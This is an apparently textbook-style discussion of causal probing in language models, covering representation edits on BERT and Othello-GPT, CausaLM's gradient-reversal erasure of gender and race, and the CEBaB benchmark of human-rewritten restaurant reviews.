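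Suppose a concept has one value when two coordinates have the same sign and the other value when their signs differ. No straight line separates the two values, but a nonlinear probe can use the product of the coordinates as its score. At (3, 1) the score is 3, and lowering either coordinate reduces it. With ε = 1.5, FGSM lowers both and produces (1.5, −0.5), whose score is −0.75. At (−3, −1) the score is also 3, but FGSM has to raise both coordinates to reduce it, which gives (−1.5, 0.5). The two edits change the concept's value in the same way but move the vectors in opposite directions, and no fixed direction would have worked for both with this ε.

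A nonlinear probe takes more training than a linear one, and the gradient has to be recomputed for each representation. A more serious problem is that the techniques are designed to fool classifiers, so a gradient edit may exploit a weakness in the probe and change its prediction without changing anything the language model uses.

### Measuring completeness and selectivity

An edit guided by a probe will usually change that probe's prediction, so Canby and colleagues trained separate validation probes to judge the edits. They worked with BERT and more than a million Wikipedia sentences, keeping those where both the singular and plural forms of the verb were in BERT's vocabulary. In "The boy with the keys locks the door", the target concept is the grammatical number of the subject, "boy". The concept to preserve is the number of "keys", the noun just before the hidden verb, which doesn't affect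 the verb's form.

The researchers used 40 percent of the sentences to train the probes that guided the edits, another 40 percent to train the validation probes, and the remaining 20 percent to test the results. They sampled the validation data so that the two concepts were independent, but left the natural correlation in the data for the other probes because researchers can't always remove it in practice. In the final layer, the validation probes identified the subject's number with 99.4 percent accuracy and the other noun's with 88.4 percent.

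Completeness compares the validation probe's prediction after the edit with the prediction that a perfect edit would produce. The comparison uses total variation distance, written δ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a value change,

completeness = 1 − δ(P′, P*)

where P′ is the probe's prediction after the edit and P* puts all the probability on the new value. With two values this reduces to the probability of the new one. If an edit is supposed to turn singular into plural and the probe then gives plural a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9.

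For erasure, the ideal prediction spreads the probability evenly over the k possible values:

completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · δ(P′, P*)

The factor in front makes the scale run from 0 to 1. If the probe still gives singular a probability of 0.9 after erasure, its distance from an even split is 0.4, and completeness is only 0.2.

Selectivity compares the validation probe's predictions for the other concept before and after the edit:

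selectivity = 1 − δ(Q′, Q) / m

Q is the prediction before the edit, Q′ is the prediction after it, and m is the largest possible distance from Q. Suppose the probe gives "keys" a 0.8 probability of being plural before the edit and 0.6 after it. The distance is 0.2 and m is 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75.

Reliability combines the two scores through their harmonic mean:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

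The harmonic mean is low if either score is low. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its harmonic mean is zero if its completeness is zero.

### Which edits were most reliable

In the February 2025 version of the study, AlterRep was clearly the most reliable method in BERT's final layer. The table shows each method's most reliable strength setting.

| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
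|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear value change | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | gradient value change | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | gradient value change | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | gradient value change | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient edits changed the subject's number fairly thoroughly but also altered much of the information the validation probe could detect about the other noun. The erasure methods altered less of that information but were also less thorough in removing the subject's number. Any edit became less selective when its strength was raised far enough, and past that point its reliability levelled off or fell.

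AlterRep achieved its best score at a scale of 0.1, compared with the scale of 4 used in the relative-clause experiment. At a scale of 0.1, (3, 1) becomes (−0.3, 1), just across the dividing plane. The two experiments edited different concepts in different layers, so the best scale for one may not suit the other. Still, a scale of 4 may be far stronger than a value change requires, and a researcher with validation probes can check this before interpreting the model's output.

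Linear edits fared much less well in the comparison by layer. All three gradient methods were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep led only in layers 10 to 12. PGD and FGSM achieved the best scores of any method in any layer when applied to layer 4. For grammatical number, gradient edits therefore did better than AlterRep in the middle layers, where AlterRep had changed BERT's handling of relative clauses.

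Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode task-relevant information less linearly in early and middle layers than in late ones. One reason to expect this is that the model predicts words from its final representation with a mostly linear calculation, while an early representation still has to go through many nonlinear steps. Canby and colleagues add that the result neither confirms nor refutes the general hypothesis that models represent concepts linearly.

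The study changed before it appeared in conference proceedings in December 2025. The abstract of that version concludes that nonlinear edits are "almost always more reliable than linear interventions", and makes no exception for the later layers. AlterRep's lead in the final layer is therefore provisional at best. Both versions report a trade-off between completeness and selectivity, and find that more complete and reliable edits affect the model's behaviour more.

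That effect was large in the earlier version. Before any edit, BERT gave the correct verb form the higher probability in 98.6 percent of the test sentences. AlterRep lowered this share almost to zero at most settings, so BERT nearly always chose the form that agreed with the edited number. Gradient edits could lower it as far, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where selectivity was much lower. Measuring only the effect on the output would have missed this difference.

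### What the reliability scores leave open

The poor scores for erasure partly reflect how completeness is defined. It is highest when the validation probe gives every value the same probability, but a probe with no information about the concept should predict each value at its frequency in the training data. If 70 percent of subjects in that data are singular, the probe should give singular a probability of 0.7 after a perfect erasure. Because this is 0.2 away from an even split, the erasure would receive a completeness of only 0.6, even though it would be a complete success by LEACE's standard.

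INLP's score of 0.33 corresponds to an average distance of about 0.33 from an even split. A probe that gave one value a probability of about 0.83 for every edited vector would produce this score, whether it favoured the original value each time or always favoured singular. If it favoured the original value, the edit left most of the concept behind. If it always favoured singular, the edit removed the concept and the probe responded oddly to unfamiliar input.

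Canby and colleagues recognize a version of this problem. In their implementation, AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, yet its reliability is nearly twice as high. They argue that erasure itself is probably the cause, since no English sentence has a subject without number. The validation probes' training data contained no vectors without number, whereas a vector with a changed value has natural counterparts in sentences where "boys" replaces "boy". This is a good reason to prefer changing a concept's value to erasing it when the concept has no neutral value, but it is weaker evidence that INLP leaves more of the concept in the representation.

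The experiment tested selectivity on only one other concept, so AlterRep's score of 0.72 doesn't measure whether the edit also changed the verb's tense or the subject's identity. Some of the damage to the other noun's number may also come from the correlation the researchers left in the training data, since a probe that partly relies on "keys" to classify "boy" will direct the edit at both. Separate validation probes are a much better test than the original probe, but adversarial changes that fool one neural network often fool another trained on similar data. The completeness of gradient edits could therefore be somewhat overstated.

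*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own output scores instead of a probe to guide the edit. The method takes two words that express the concept's two values, such as "is" and "are", and moves the representation in the direction that most increases the score of "are" minus the score of "is". In the final layer, this direction is d = u − v, where u and v are the vectors that the model uses to score "are" and "is".

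Subtracting v matters because the two verbs have a lot in common. If u = (1, 2) and v = (0, 2), then d = (1, 0), and a step of length 1 along d raises the difference in scores by 1. An equal step along u raises both scores and widens the difference by only 0.45. When the angle between u and d is more than 90 degrees, a step along u raises the score for "is" more than the score for "are".

Using Canby and colleagues' measures, Khorasani and colleagues report consistently higher reliability for the edit than for earlier methods on verb agreement and on CausalGym, a collection of grammatical tests. They tested the small Pythia-70M and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The edit is easier to set up because it needs no labelled examples for training a probe, but it works only for concepts that appear directly in the choice of the next word.

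The edit also starts from the answer the researcher wants and works back to a representation that produces it. In the final layer, adding enough of d will make any model prefer "are", whether or not it represents the subject's number. This makes the method useful for controlling a model, but it gives weaker evidence than AlterRep that the model uses grammatical number, because AlterRep takes its directions from the concept's labels and could have had no effect on the verb.

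Khorasani and colleagues also describe their edits, and those in earlier work, as interventions rather than counterfactuals in Pearl's sense. Replacing a vector inside the model doesn't rerun the process that produced the sentence while holding all other circumstances fixed.

### A model that knows only the moves

The number of a subject has a clear effect on the verb, but most concepts have no rule that gives the correct output after an edit. Board games have such rules. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. If a researcher flips one disc in a model's representation of the board, the rules determine exactly which moves should then be legal.

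Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT only to predict the next move, using lists of moves from millions of randomly generated games. Each move appeared only as the name of a square, and the model never saw a board or the rules. It learned to make moves that were almost always legal.

The researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty to find out whether Othello-GPT kept track of the board. The best linear probes had error rates of about 20 percent, while probes with one hidden layer reached 1.7 percent. This suggested that Othello-GPT represented the board, but not linearly.

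They then changed the colour of single discs with gradient edits. They edited each layer in turn, from the middle of the network onwards, because a later layer could otherwise recover the original board from the representations of earlier moves. To measure errors, they compared the model's N most probable moves with the N legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Judged against the edited board, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

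After the edit, the model produced the correct legal moves for a different board, which is stronger evidence of fidelity than a validation probe can give. An edit that changed only the probe's output would not have had this effect. A general disturbance would not have either, because flipping one disc typically makes some moves legal and others illegal and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Black and white, or mine and theirs

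Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. When the researchers labelled each square "mine", "theirs" or "empty", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black", "white" or "empty", linear probes were more than 99 percent accurate in the later layers.

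The reason becomes clear with two coordinates. Let the first be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let the second be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The four combinations are:

| Disc | Player to move | Owner | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | mine | (1, 1) |
| Black | White | theirs | (−1, −1) |
| White | White | mine | (1, −1) |
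| White | Black | theirs | (−1, 1) |

If both players are equally likely to move next, black and white discs both have an average representation of (0, 0). The theorem behind LEACE then implies that no linear classifier can predict colour with a lower convex loss than a constant guess. But the first coordinate alone separates "mine" from "theirs" perfectly. Colour depends on whether the two coordinates have the same sign, as in the gradient edit example, so a nonlinear probe can recover it.

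The example also shows that a partial test could be misleading. A linear probe trained only on positions where Black is about to move would learn to read colour from the first coordinate without error, but it would be wrong about every disc when White is about to move. The earlier linear probes covered both kinds of position, and much of their 80 percent accuracy probably came from recognizing empty squares, which are the same under either set of labels.

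Ownership is also the more useful concept for Othello-GPT's task. The rules treat the players alike, so a model that represents "mine" and "theirs" can use the same procedure to find legal moves every turn. A model that represented black and white would have to determine whose turn it was and then apply one of two mirror-image procedures. The researchers chose colour because people describe the board that way, but nothing in the training favoured representing it by colour.

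Simple linear edits also worked with the new labels. Nanda and colleagues moved the representation along the direction for "mine" or "theirs" on a chosen square. The model's predictions then averaged about 0.10 errors when compared with the changed board, about the same as with the earlier gradient edits. The linear edits required neither a nonlinear probe nor a new gradient for each position.

The result means that a linear probe may fail either because the model encodes the concept nonlinearly or because the researcher has labelled a combination of two concepts that the model encodes separately and linearly. Similarly, Canby and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether gradient edits did better in BERT's early layers because BERT represents grammatical number nonlinearly there, or because it represents something related to number for which nobody has yet tried the right labels.

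Linear edits take little compute and are accurate when the labels match the model's own variables, but finding such labels may take a good deal of insight. Matching labels matter less with a nonlinear probe. Li and colleagues made accurate edits without them, because they could follow the probe's gradient from black to white without knowing how the model represented ownership. However, following the gradient can also change the wrong variable. In the four-way example, a black disc at (1, 1) can become white by moving to (−1, 1), which changes its owner, or to (1, −1), which changes whose turn it is. The second edit would give the chosen square the right colour but reverse the colour of every other disc on the board.

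Othello-GPT is a favourable case for editing activations because the model is small, the game has exact rules and the output depends almost entirely on the board. It also shows that editing activations can create counterfactuals that rewriting the input cannot. Li and colleagues tested boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, so they had no text to rewrite. After the edit, the model averaged only 0.06 errors on these boards.

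## Retraining the encoder: CausaLM on gender and race

CausaLM retrains a copy of BERT to remove a concept from its representations, whereas the edits to BERT and Othello-GPT left the models' weights unchanged. Feder and colleagues tested the method on sentences for which they could compute the true effect of gender or race. They compared it with INLP, the iterative linear eraser, on the same sentences.

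### Why they did not rewrite the texts

Rewriting by hand was costly, and for some concepts an editor would hardly know where to start. Feder and colleagues give the example of a psychiatric note in a doctor's wordy style. If that doctor sees many depressed patients, a classifier may learn to treat wordiness as a sign of depression and then fail on another doctor's notes. To test for this, an editor would have to shorten the note throughout. But replacing the long words might also change the medical content, and the editor would have no way to test for that in advance. For other concepts, deleting a few words isn't enough. A classifier could probably still identify the politician in a news article from the rest of the text after the name was removed.

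Feder and colleagues also doubted that text generators could yet match what Goyal and colleagues had done with images. Measuring an individual effect requires two realistic articles that differ only in the politician they discuss. Their doubt was reasonable when GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, was recent, but later language models have made it outdated.

### From a causal graph to a new encoder

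The method starts with a causal graph. In the gender experiment, arrows run from mood, gender, race and place to the text, and gender and race may share a hidden cause. The researcher then chooses a treated concept, whose effect they want to measure, and one or more control concepts. Feder and colleagues controlled for race when they treated gender, and vice versa.

Concepts influence the text, and the text determines the representation. CausaLM simplifies this by modeling the concepts as acting directly on the representation, so that a researcher can intervene on the encoder without writing new text. The new encoder must produce the same output for two sentences that differ only in the treated concept.

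Building a BERT classifier takes up to three stages. BERT first learns from a huge collection of text, then optionally trains further on other data, and finally supplies representations to task-specific layers that learn from labelled examples. CausaLM intervenes at the second stage. The copy of BERT continues with its two original tasks, predicting hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another, so that it keeps its general ability with language. Feder and colleagues add two heads, which are small classifiers that read the encoder's output. One predicts the control concept and the other predicts the treated concept. The loss for the encoder is

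L = L_mlm + L_nsp + L_cc − λL_tc

Each term is an average over the training sentences. L_mlm is the loss for predicting hidden words, L_nsp the loss for judging whether two sentences are consecutive, L_cc the loss for predicting the control concept, and L_tc the loss for predicting the treated concept. Feder and colleagues set λ, the weight of the last term, to 1.

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls when the head for the treated concept does worse. The head must still keep improving, because a poor classifier could fail even if the representation still contained the concept. Gradient reversal, a technique from research on adapting models to new kinds of data, achieves both by placing an extra layer between the encoder and the head. When a sentence passes forward, this layer leaves the representation unchanged. When the training signal passes back, the layer multiplies it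 by −λ before it reaches the encoder. So if raising some weight in the encoder would help the head recognize gender, the update lowers that weight, while still adjusting the head's own weights to improve its accuracy.

An encoder can raise a classifier's loss without removing information. For example, it could make sentences about women look like sentences about men and vice versa, so that the classifier head was always wrong. All the information about gender would still be there, and the head could recover it by reversing its answers. Because the head keeps learning, this swap should not last, and training can settle only when the head does no better than guessing from the overall frequencies. Researchers have to check whether each training run gets that far.

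For the third stage, the researchers train a new mood classifier on the altered encoder and compare its predictions with those of a classifier trained on the original one. They call the resulting estimate the textual representation-based average treatment effect, or TReATE:

TReATE = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ |pₖ(x) − p′ₖ(x)|

Here N is the number of test sentences x, pₖ(x) is the probability that the original classifier gives to class k, and p′ₖ(x) is the probability from the classifier with the altered encoder. If the original classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the altered one gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the sentence contributes 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The largest possible value is 2. Half the effect is the amount of probability that moved between classes, so an effect of 0.086 means that about 4 percentage points moved.

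### Sentences built from templates

To measure the true effect, Feder and colleagues needed pairs of sentences that differed only in gender or only in race. They built them by enlarging the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of template sentences for detecting bias. The resulting Enriched Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEEC) has 33,738 sentences made from 42 templates, compared with 11 templates in the original. A typical template is "<person> made me feel <emotion> whenever I came near". Names and words such as "he" and "she" indicate gender, and European or African-American names indicate race. Phrases added before and after the main clause, along with irrelevant "noise" sentences, raise the median length from 6 words to 14. A classifier must assign each sentence to one of five mood states.

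Because a program fills in the templates, it can also produce each sentence's counterfactual, changing "A woman is walking towards her son" to "A man is walking towards his son". The true effect is the average difference between the original classifier's predictions for the two versions, where the difference is again the sum of the absolute changes over the moods.

The researchers made three versions of the data with different correlations between the treated concept and mood. For gender, the correlation is 0.001 in the balanced version, 0.074 in the gentle version and 0.245 in the aggressive version. The figures for race are almost the same. Gender and race are most useful for predicting mood in the aggressive version, so a working method should show a larger effect for a classifier trained on it.

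### How close the estimates came

The table gives the true effects and the estimates, with confidence intervals in brackets. "Comparison of averages", the misleading method from the restaurant example, subtracts the average prediction for sentences about one group from the average for the other.

| Concept and data | True effect | CausaLM | Comparison of averages | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 0.086 (0.082–0.090) | 0.125 (0.110–0.140) | 0.020 (0.000–0.050) | 0.313 (0.304–0.321) |
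| Gender, gentle | 0.113 (0.108–0.118) | 0.135 (0.120–0.150) | 0.076 (0.072–0.080) | 0.331 (0.322–0.340) |
| Gender, aggressive | 0.210 (0.203–0.217) | 0.241 (0.229–0.253) | 0.057 (0.051–0.063) | 0.437 (0.427–0.448) |
| Race, balanced | 0.014 (0.012–0.016) | 0.046 (0.038–0.054) | 0.080 (0.020–0.140) | 0.591 (0.578–0.605) |
| Race, gentle | 0.027 (0.024–0.030) | 0.040 (0.032–0.048) | 0.044 (0.028–0.070) | 0.621 (0.607–0.635) |
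| Race, aggressive | 0.345 (0.333–0.357) | 0.332 (0.324–0.340) | 0.190 (0.080–0.300) | 0.650 (0.636–0.664) |

(The published interval for the comparison of averages on balanced race data runs from 0.02 to 0.014, which must be a misprint for 0.14.)

CausaLM is closest to the truth in every row. Its largest error is 0.039 and its average error is about 0.025, while INLP's average error is about 0.36. INLP also ranks the concepts in the wrong order. In balanced data, gender matters about six times as much as race, but a researcher relying on INLP would conclude that race matters nearly twice as much as gender.

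CausaLM looks less accurate in relative terms when the true effect is small. For race in balanced data, its estimate is more than three times the true effect, and an estimate of zero would have been closer. In the gentle version, the true effect of race doubles, while CausaLM's estimate falls slightly. The method can distinguish a large effect from a small one on these sentences, but an auditor could not tell from an estimate of 0.046 whether race had any effect.

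The comparison of averages may be better than it looks here. It takes absolute values after averaging over sentences, but the true effect is calculated by taking them before. Suppose that swapping the gender raises the probability of anger by 0.05 in half of the sentences and lowers it by 0.05 in the other half. If there are only two moods, the true effect, as computed here, is 0.1, but the difference between the averages is zero. Some of the underestimation therefore comes from the order of these operations and not from confounding.

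The effect is clearest in a separate experiment on product and movie reviews, where Feder and colleagues measured how much adjectives affect a sentiment classifier. A program made the counterfactuals by deleting the adjectives, turning "It's a lovely table" into "It's a table". In the balanced data, the true effect was 0.397 and the comparison of averages gave 0.01, probably because the deletions made favourable reviews less favourable and unfavourable ones less unfavourable. CausaLM estimated 0.385. It gave 0.351 in the gentle version, where the true effect was 0.376, and 0.603 in the aggressive version, where the true effect was 0.634.

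### The second classifier

The true effect comes from running two sentences through the same classifier, whereas CausaLM runs a single sentence through two separately trained classifiers. Feder and colleagues write both classifiers as f, but Abraham and colleagues mark the second as a different classifier when they restate the formula.

Two classifiers trained on the same task and data will still give slightly different probabilities, and because TReATE uses absolute values, these differences can't cancel out. Suppose race has no effect and there are only two moods. The original classifier gives joy a probability of 0.50 for two sentences, and the second classifier gives it 0.52 for one and 0.48 for the other. The average difference is zero, but each sentence contributes 0.04 to TReATE, 0.02 for each mood. This is close to CausaLM's whole estimate for race in balanced data.

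The errors fit this explanation. Random disagreement should inflate small effects most, and CausaLM overestimated the five smallest effects in the table. It slightly underestimated the four largest effects in the study, which were the effect of race in the aggressive data and all three effects of adjectives.

Feder and colleagues included a control that could measure the inflation. TReATE(O, MLM) compares the original encoder with a copy trained further on the same sentences, but only to predict hidden words. This training does not target gender or race, so any difference between the two must come from the extra training and the second classifier. A value of about 0.03 for race in balanced data would account for the entire excess, but the tables comparing the estimates with the true effects omit this figure. The researchers report very similar results when they used the further-trained copy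 instead of the original as the baseline, so the estimates are unlikely to reflect mainly BERT's adaptation to the template sentences. Random disagreement could still inflate them, because this comparison also involves two classifiers.

A more direct test would be to train the mood classifier several times on one encoder, from different random starting points, and compute TReATE between the runs. The study used a single random seed, so its confidence intervals reflect only the variation between test sentences, not between training runs.

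Even without any randomness, TReATE measures something slightly different from the causal concept effect. In the aggressive data, the original classifier can use gender as a clue to mood. The second classifier, trained without access to gender, must find other clues and may rely more on the emotion words. TReATE therefore measures how the classifier would differ if it had been trained without access to gender, while the causal concept effect measures how the existing classifier's output would change if the person's gender were different.

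### Was INLP treated fairly?

The comparison put INLP at several disadvantages. CausaLM could adjust all 12 layers of BERT, and its mood classifier used the top-layer vectors of every word. INLP received only one vector per sentence, that of the marker BERT places at the start of each text, and this BERT had no further training on these sentences. The researchers classified INLP's output with logistic regression, the default in its published code, and kept the code's other default settings. The INLP column therefore compares two classifiers that differ in type and input, in addition to any difference in gender or race.

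For gender, INLP's estimate exceeds the true effect by 0.227, 0.218 and 0.227 in the three versions of the data. From the balanced to the aggressive version, the true effect and INLP's estimate both rise by 0.124. The excess stays nearly constant while the true effect more than doubles, which suggests a fixed mismatch between the classifiers. One could measure this mismatch by training logistic regression on the same vectors without erasing anything and comparing its predictions with the original classifier's. For race, the excess is larger and less regular, at 0.577, 0.594 and 0.305, so a mismatch of the same size cannot be the whole explanation.

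Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP overestimates the effects because it does not preserve control concepts. This is a weakness of the method, but by their own figures it can explain little of the excess in the balanced data. The true effects of the two concepts are 0.086 and 0.014, so even if INLP had destroyed race completely while erasing gender, the predictions should change by at most about 0.10. This limit is rough, because erasing two concepts is not the same as swapping them. INLP's estimates were 0.313 for gender and 0.591 for race. The rest of the excess must come from something else, such as the change of classifier or the loss of information about mood. A loss of mood information is plausible, because INLP often removes far more directions than a concept needs.

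The result shows that INLP with default settings can give badly misleading effect estimates when used this way. It is much weaker evidence against linear erasure in general. A fair test would give both methods the same inputs and the same type of classifier. LEACE, which removes only one direction for a concept with two values, also did not yet exist. Abraham and colleagues later found the ranking largely reversed on natural restaurant reviews.

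### Erasing gender and swapping it

CausaLM assumes that a concept can be removed. Adjectives fit this assumption because a sentence can do without them, and the adjective experiment measures the true effect by removing them too. Gender and race fit less well. The gender experiment measures the true effect by changing a woman into a man, while CausaLM compares a sentence about a woman with a representation that encodes no gender. Feder and colleagues nevertheless cite the closeness of CausaLM's estimates to the true effects as evidence that the method works.

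We can work out what a perfect erasure should give. Let p be the original classifier's prediction for a sentence about a woman, p* its prediction for the same sentence about a man, and q the prediction after erasure, which must be the same for both. By the triangle inequality,

|p − p*| ≤ |p − q| + |p* − q|

The left side is the effect of the swap, and the right side is the sum of the two effects of erasure. Averaged over a test set with equal numbers of both versions, the effect of erasure is therefore at least half the effect of the swap. It is exactly half when q lies between the other two predictions. For example, with two moods, if the probability of joy is 0.60 for the woman and 0.50 for the man, the swap has an effect of 0.20. An erasure that changes both probabilities to 0.55 has an effect of 0.10.

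By this reasoning, erasing gender in balanced data might give about 0.043, half of the true 0.086, but CausaLM gave 0.125. For race in the aggressive data, half of the true effect would be 0.17, and CausaLM gave 0.332. These lower figures are not the correct answers either, because the theory does not require the prediction after erasure to lie between the other two, especially when it comes from a separately trained classifier. The theory also does not require the estimate to equal the effect of a swap. The close agreement in the table is an empirical finding about one set of template sentences, and it could partly result from errors that happen to offset the difference between erasing and swapping.

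CausaLM has only one altered encoder for each concept and no way to set the concept to a particular value. It therefore cannot estimate the effect of changing a concept from one specified value to another, which is the effect Toker and colleagues later chose to estimate.

### What the encoder lost and kept

Even without true effects to compare with, a researcher can check whether the encoder changed as intended. Feder and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict the treated concept from three encoders: the original BERT, the copy with ordinary further training, and the copy with gradient reversal. Classifiers using the first two were very accurate, in some cases almost 100 percent. With the third, accuracy on gender and adjectives was only slightly better than chance. Race and topics also became much harder to predict, but the encoder kept more information about them.

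Training new classifiers was important for this check. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used the same kind of training to remove demographic information about writers from text classifiers' representations. The head trained alongside the encoder fell to chance level, suggesting the information was gone, but a classifier trained afterwards on the same representations did substantially better than chance. This happened across several tasks, attributes and datasets. They concluded that nobody should rely on adversarial training to remove sensitive information.

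*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) describes the same problem in models that predict age. During training, the adversarial head's predictions became less and less correlated with the attributes it was supposed to detect, but logistic regression could still recover considerable information about them afterwards. This can happen when the head is too simple to find everything the encoder retains, or when an attribute is correlated with what the model has to predict. Feder and colleagues deliberately created such a correlation in their aggressive data.

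CausaLM has some protection because its adversarial training takes place before the mood classifier learns anything, so the encoder is never trained to keep gender as a clue to mood while it is being trained to remove it. But a probe that performs slightly above chance still detects some gender information, and Feder and colleagues caution that this check measures only how well a classifier can use the representation, not what the representation contains.

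They also trained classifiers to predict the control concepts from each encoder, to check whether retraining had damaged those concepts. The loss includes a term for predicting the control concept, so the encoder was trained on what the test measures, which makes high accuracy weaker evidence that the concept was preserved. The test also doesn't measure damage to concepts that weren't chosen as controls. In the mood experiments, mood itself was the most important concept to preserve, because any loss of information about emotion would change the predictions and be counted as an effect of gender or race.

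One experiment tested whether adding a second topic as a further control would change the estimated effect of a topic typical of movie reviews. A statistical model had found the movie topic from words that tend to occur together. With the added control, the estimate fell from 0.207 to 0.190 in the balanced data and from 0.260 to 0.247 in the gentle data, but hardly changed in the aggressive data, from 0.605 to 0.607. No true effect was available for comparison, because changing a review's topic would mean rewriting the whole review, so the researchers made a partial check by comparing kinds of product. As expected, the movie topic had its largest estimated effect on movie reviews and its smallest on reviews of electronics and kitchen appliances.

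### What a user has to supply

CausaLM needs a causal graph that includes the important confounders, and labels for the treated concept and every control concept. The template sentences come with both, because the researchers wrote the program that generated them. For ordinary text, someone has to decide what influenced what. Feder and colleagues argue that methods without an explicit graph also rely on assumptions, but unstated ones, and that a stated assumption can at least be disputed. This is a fair point, but it doesn't help a researcher who has unknowingly left out a confounder.

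In some causal graphs, the effect a researcher wants may not be well defined. A patient's depression may determine which treatment the doctor suggests, and the doctor may then base the note on that suggestion. If so, nobody can say what the note would have been with the depression changed and the suggestion held fixed. When one concept causes another, removing the first also removes its influence through the second, so the estimate combines the first concept's direct and indirect effects.

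The method also requires a model that researchers can retrain. Each new concept needs its own altered encoder and classifier, which takes much more computing than a linear edit. *Quantifying Symptom Causality in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) applied CausaLM to medical text with the same gradient reversal and the same two language tasks, but left out the control concept to keep the project simple. Without it, the loss has no term that specifically preserves information about a symptom that tends to occur with the one under study. The encoder may lose information about both, and the estimate may then attribute the effect of one symptom to the other.

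## Restaurant reviews rewritten by people: the CEBaB benchmark

Feder and colleagues knew the true effects of gender and race because they had generated their sentences with a program. No such program exists for natural reviews, so Abraham and colleagues paid people to write the counterfactuals. They used their benchmark, CEBaB, to compare seven methods, including INLP and CausaLM, for estimating a concept's effect on the same texts.

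### How people rewrote the reviews

CEBaB's 15,089 texts come from 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 restaurants. Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers 25 cents per edit to change how a review rated one aspect of the restaurant, such as making its view of the food negative, and to keep everything else the same. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise. Each could be positive, negative or unknown, where "unknown" means the review doesn't reveal the diner's opinion.

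Five workers then labelled the aspects in each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99 percent of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the intended label. At least three of the five workers agreed on the star rating for 88 percent of the texts.

These checks couldn't catch every bad edit. In one pair, the version with negative ambiance reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and the version with unknown ambiance reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The rating rises from one star to five, and the benchmark attributes the whole increase to ambiance, although the diner's opinion of the entire visit has changed. Workers also carried out the same instruction differently. The collection has 176 pairs of edits that started from the same review and had the same goal. In most of these pairs the ratings differ by no more than one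 star, but a one-star difference is larger than the average effect of some aspects.

Changing a review's description of the food from negative to positive raised the human ratings by 1.84 stars on average. The same change raised them by 0.98 stars for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise. For a BERT classifier trained to predict the ratings, the corresponding increases were 1.90, 1.42, 1.27 and 0.75 stars. Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned, but service and ambiance appear to affect BERT's predictions more than they affect people's ratings. CEBaB tests explanation methods against the effects on the classifier's predictions, so a method that explains this classifier accurately should reproduce these larger effects.

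The classifier's training set contained only one text from each group of related edits. Otherwise, the classifier could have learned the effect of an aspect by comparing a review with its rewritten versions, which a classifier trained on ordinary reviews could not do.

### Three distances between effects

For a review x and its human-written counterfactual x′, the individual effect is f(x′) − f(x), as before. Here f gives a probability for each of the five ratings, so the effect is a list of five changes. An explanation method has to estimate this list without seeing x′. Its error is

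error = average of Dist(f(x′) − f(x), e(x))

where e(x) is the estimate and the average runs over all pairs of texts. Abraham and colleagues used three choices of Dist. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, and depends only on their direction. L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between them. Norm difference is the absolute difference between their lengths and ignores direction.

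Suppose that making the food worse changes the probabilities of one to five stars by (0.2, 0.2, 0, −0.2, −0.2). This vector has length 0.4. Three estimates would receive these scores:

| Estimated effect | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (−0.2, −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.2) | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| (0.01, 0.01, 0, −0.01, −0.01) | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The second estimate has a perfect norm difference, even though it gets backwards which ratings become more likely. The third has a perfect cosine distance but captures almost none of the effect's size. When an estimate is close to zero, its L2 distance and norm difference are nearly equal, because both are close to the length of the true effect.

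### The comparison of 2022

The baseline in CEBaB is a simple form of matching. To estimate the effect of better service, it predicts the aspect labels of the original review, changes the service label to positive, and randomly picks another real review with the resulting labels. The estimate is the classifier's prediction for the match minus its prediction for the original.

S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect labels, then changes one label and calculates how much the prediction changes. The study also included the comparison of averages and TCAV, which measures how sensitive the classifier's output is to changes along a concept's direction. ConceptSHAP estimates how much a concept adds to the prediction, averaged over different combinations of the other concepts. As a check, the researchers also scored the difference between two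 random sets of probabilities.

These are the errors for BERT with five rating classes, averaged over five training runs. Lower is better.

| Method | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on labels | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Comparison of averages | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
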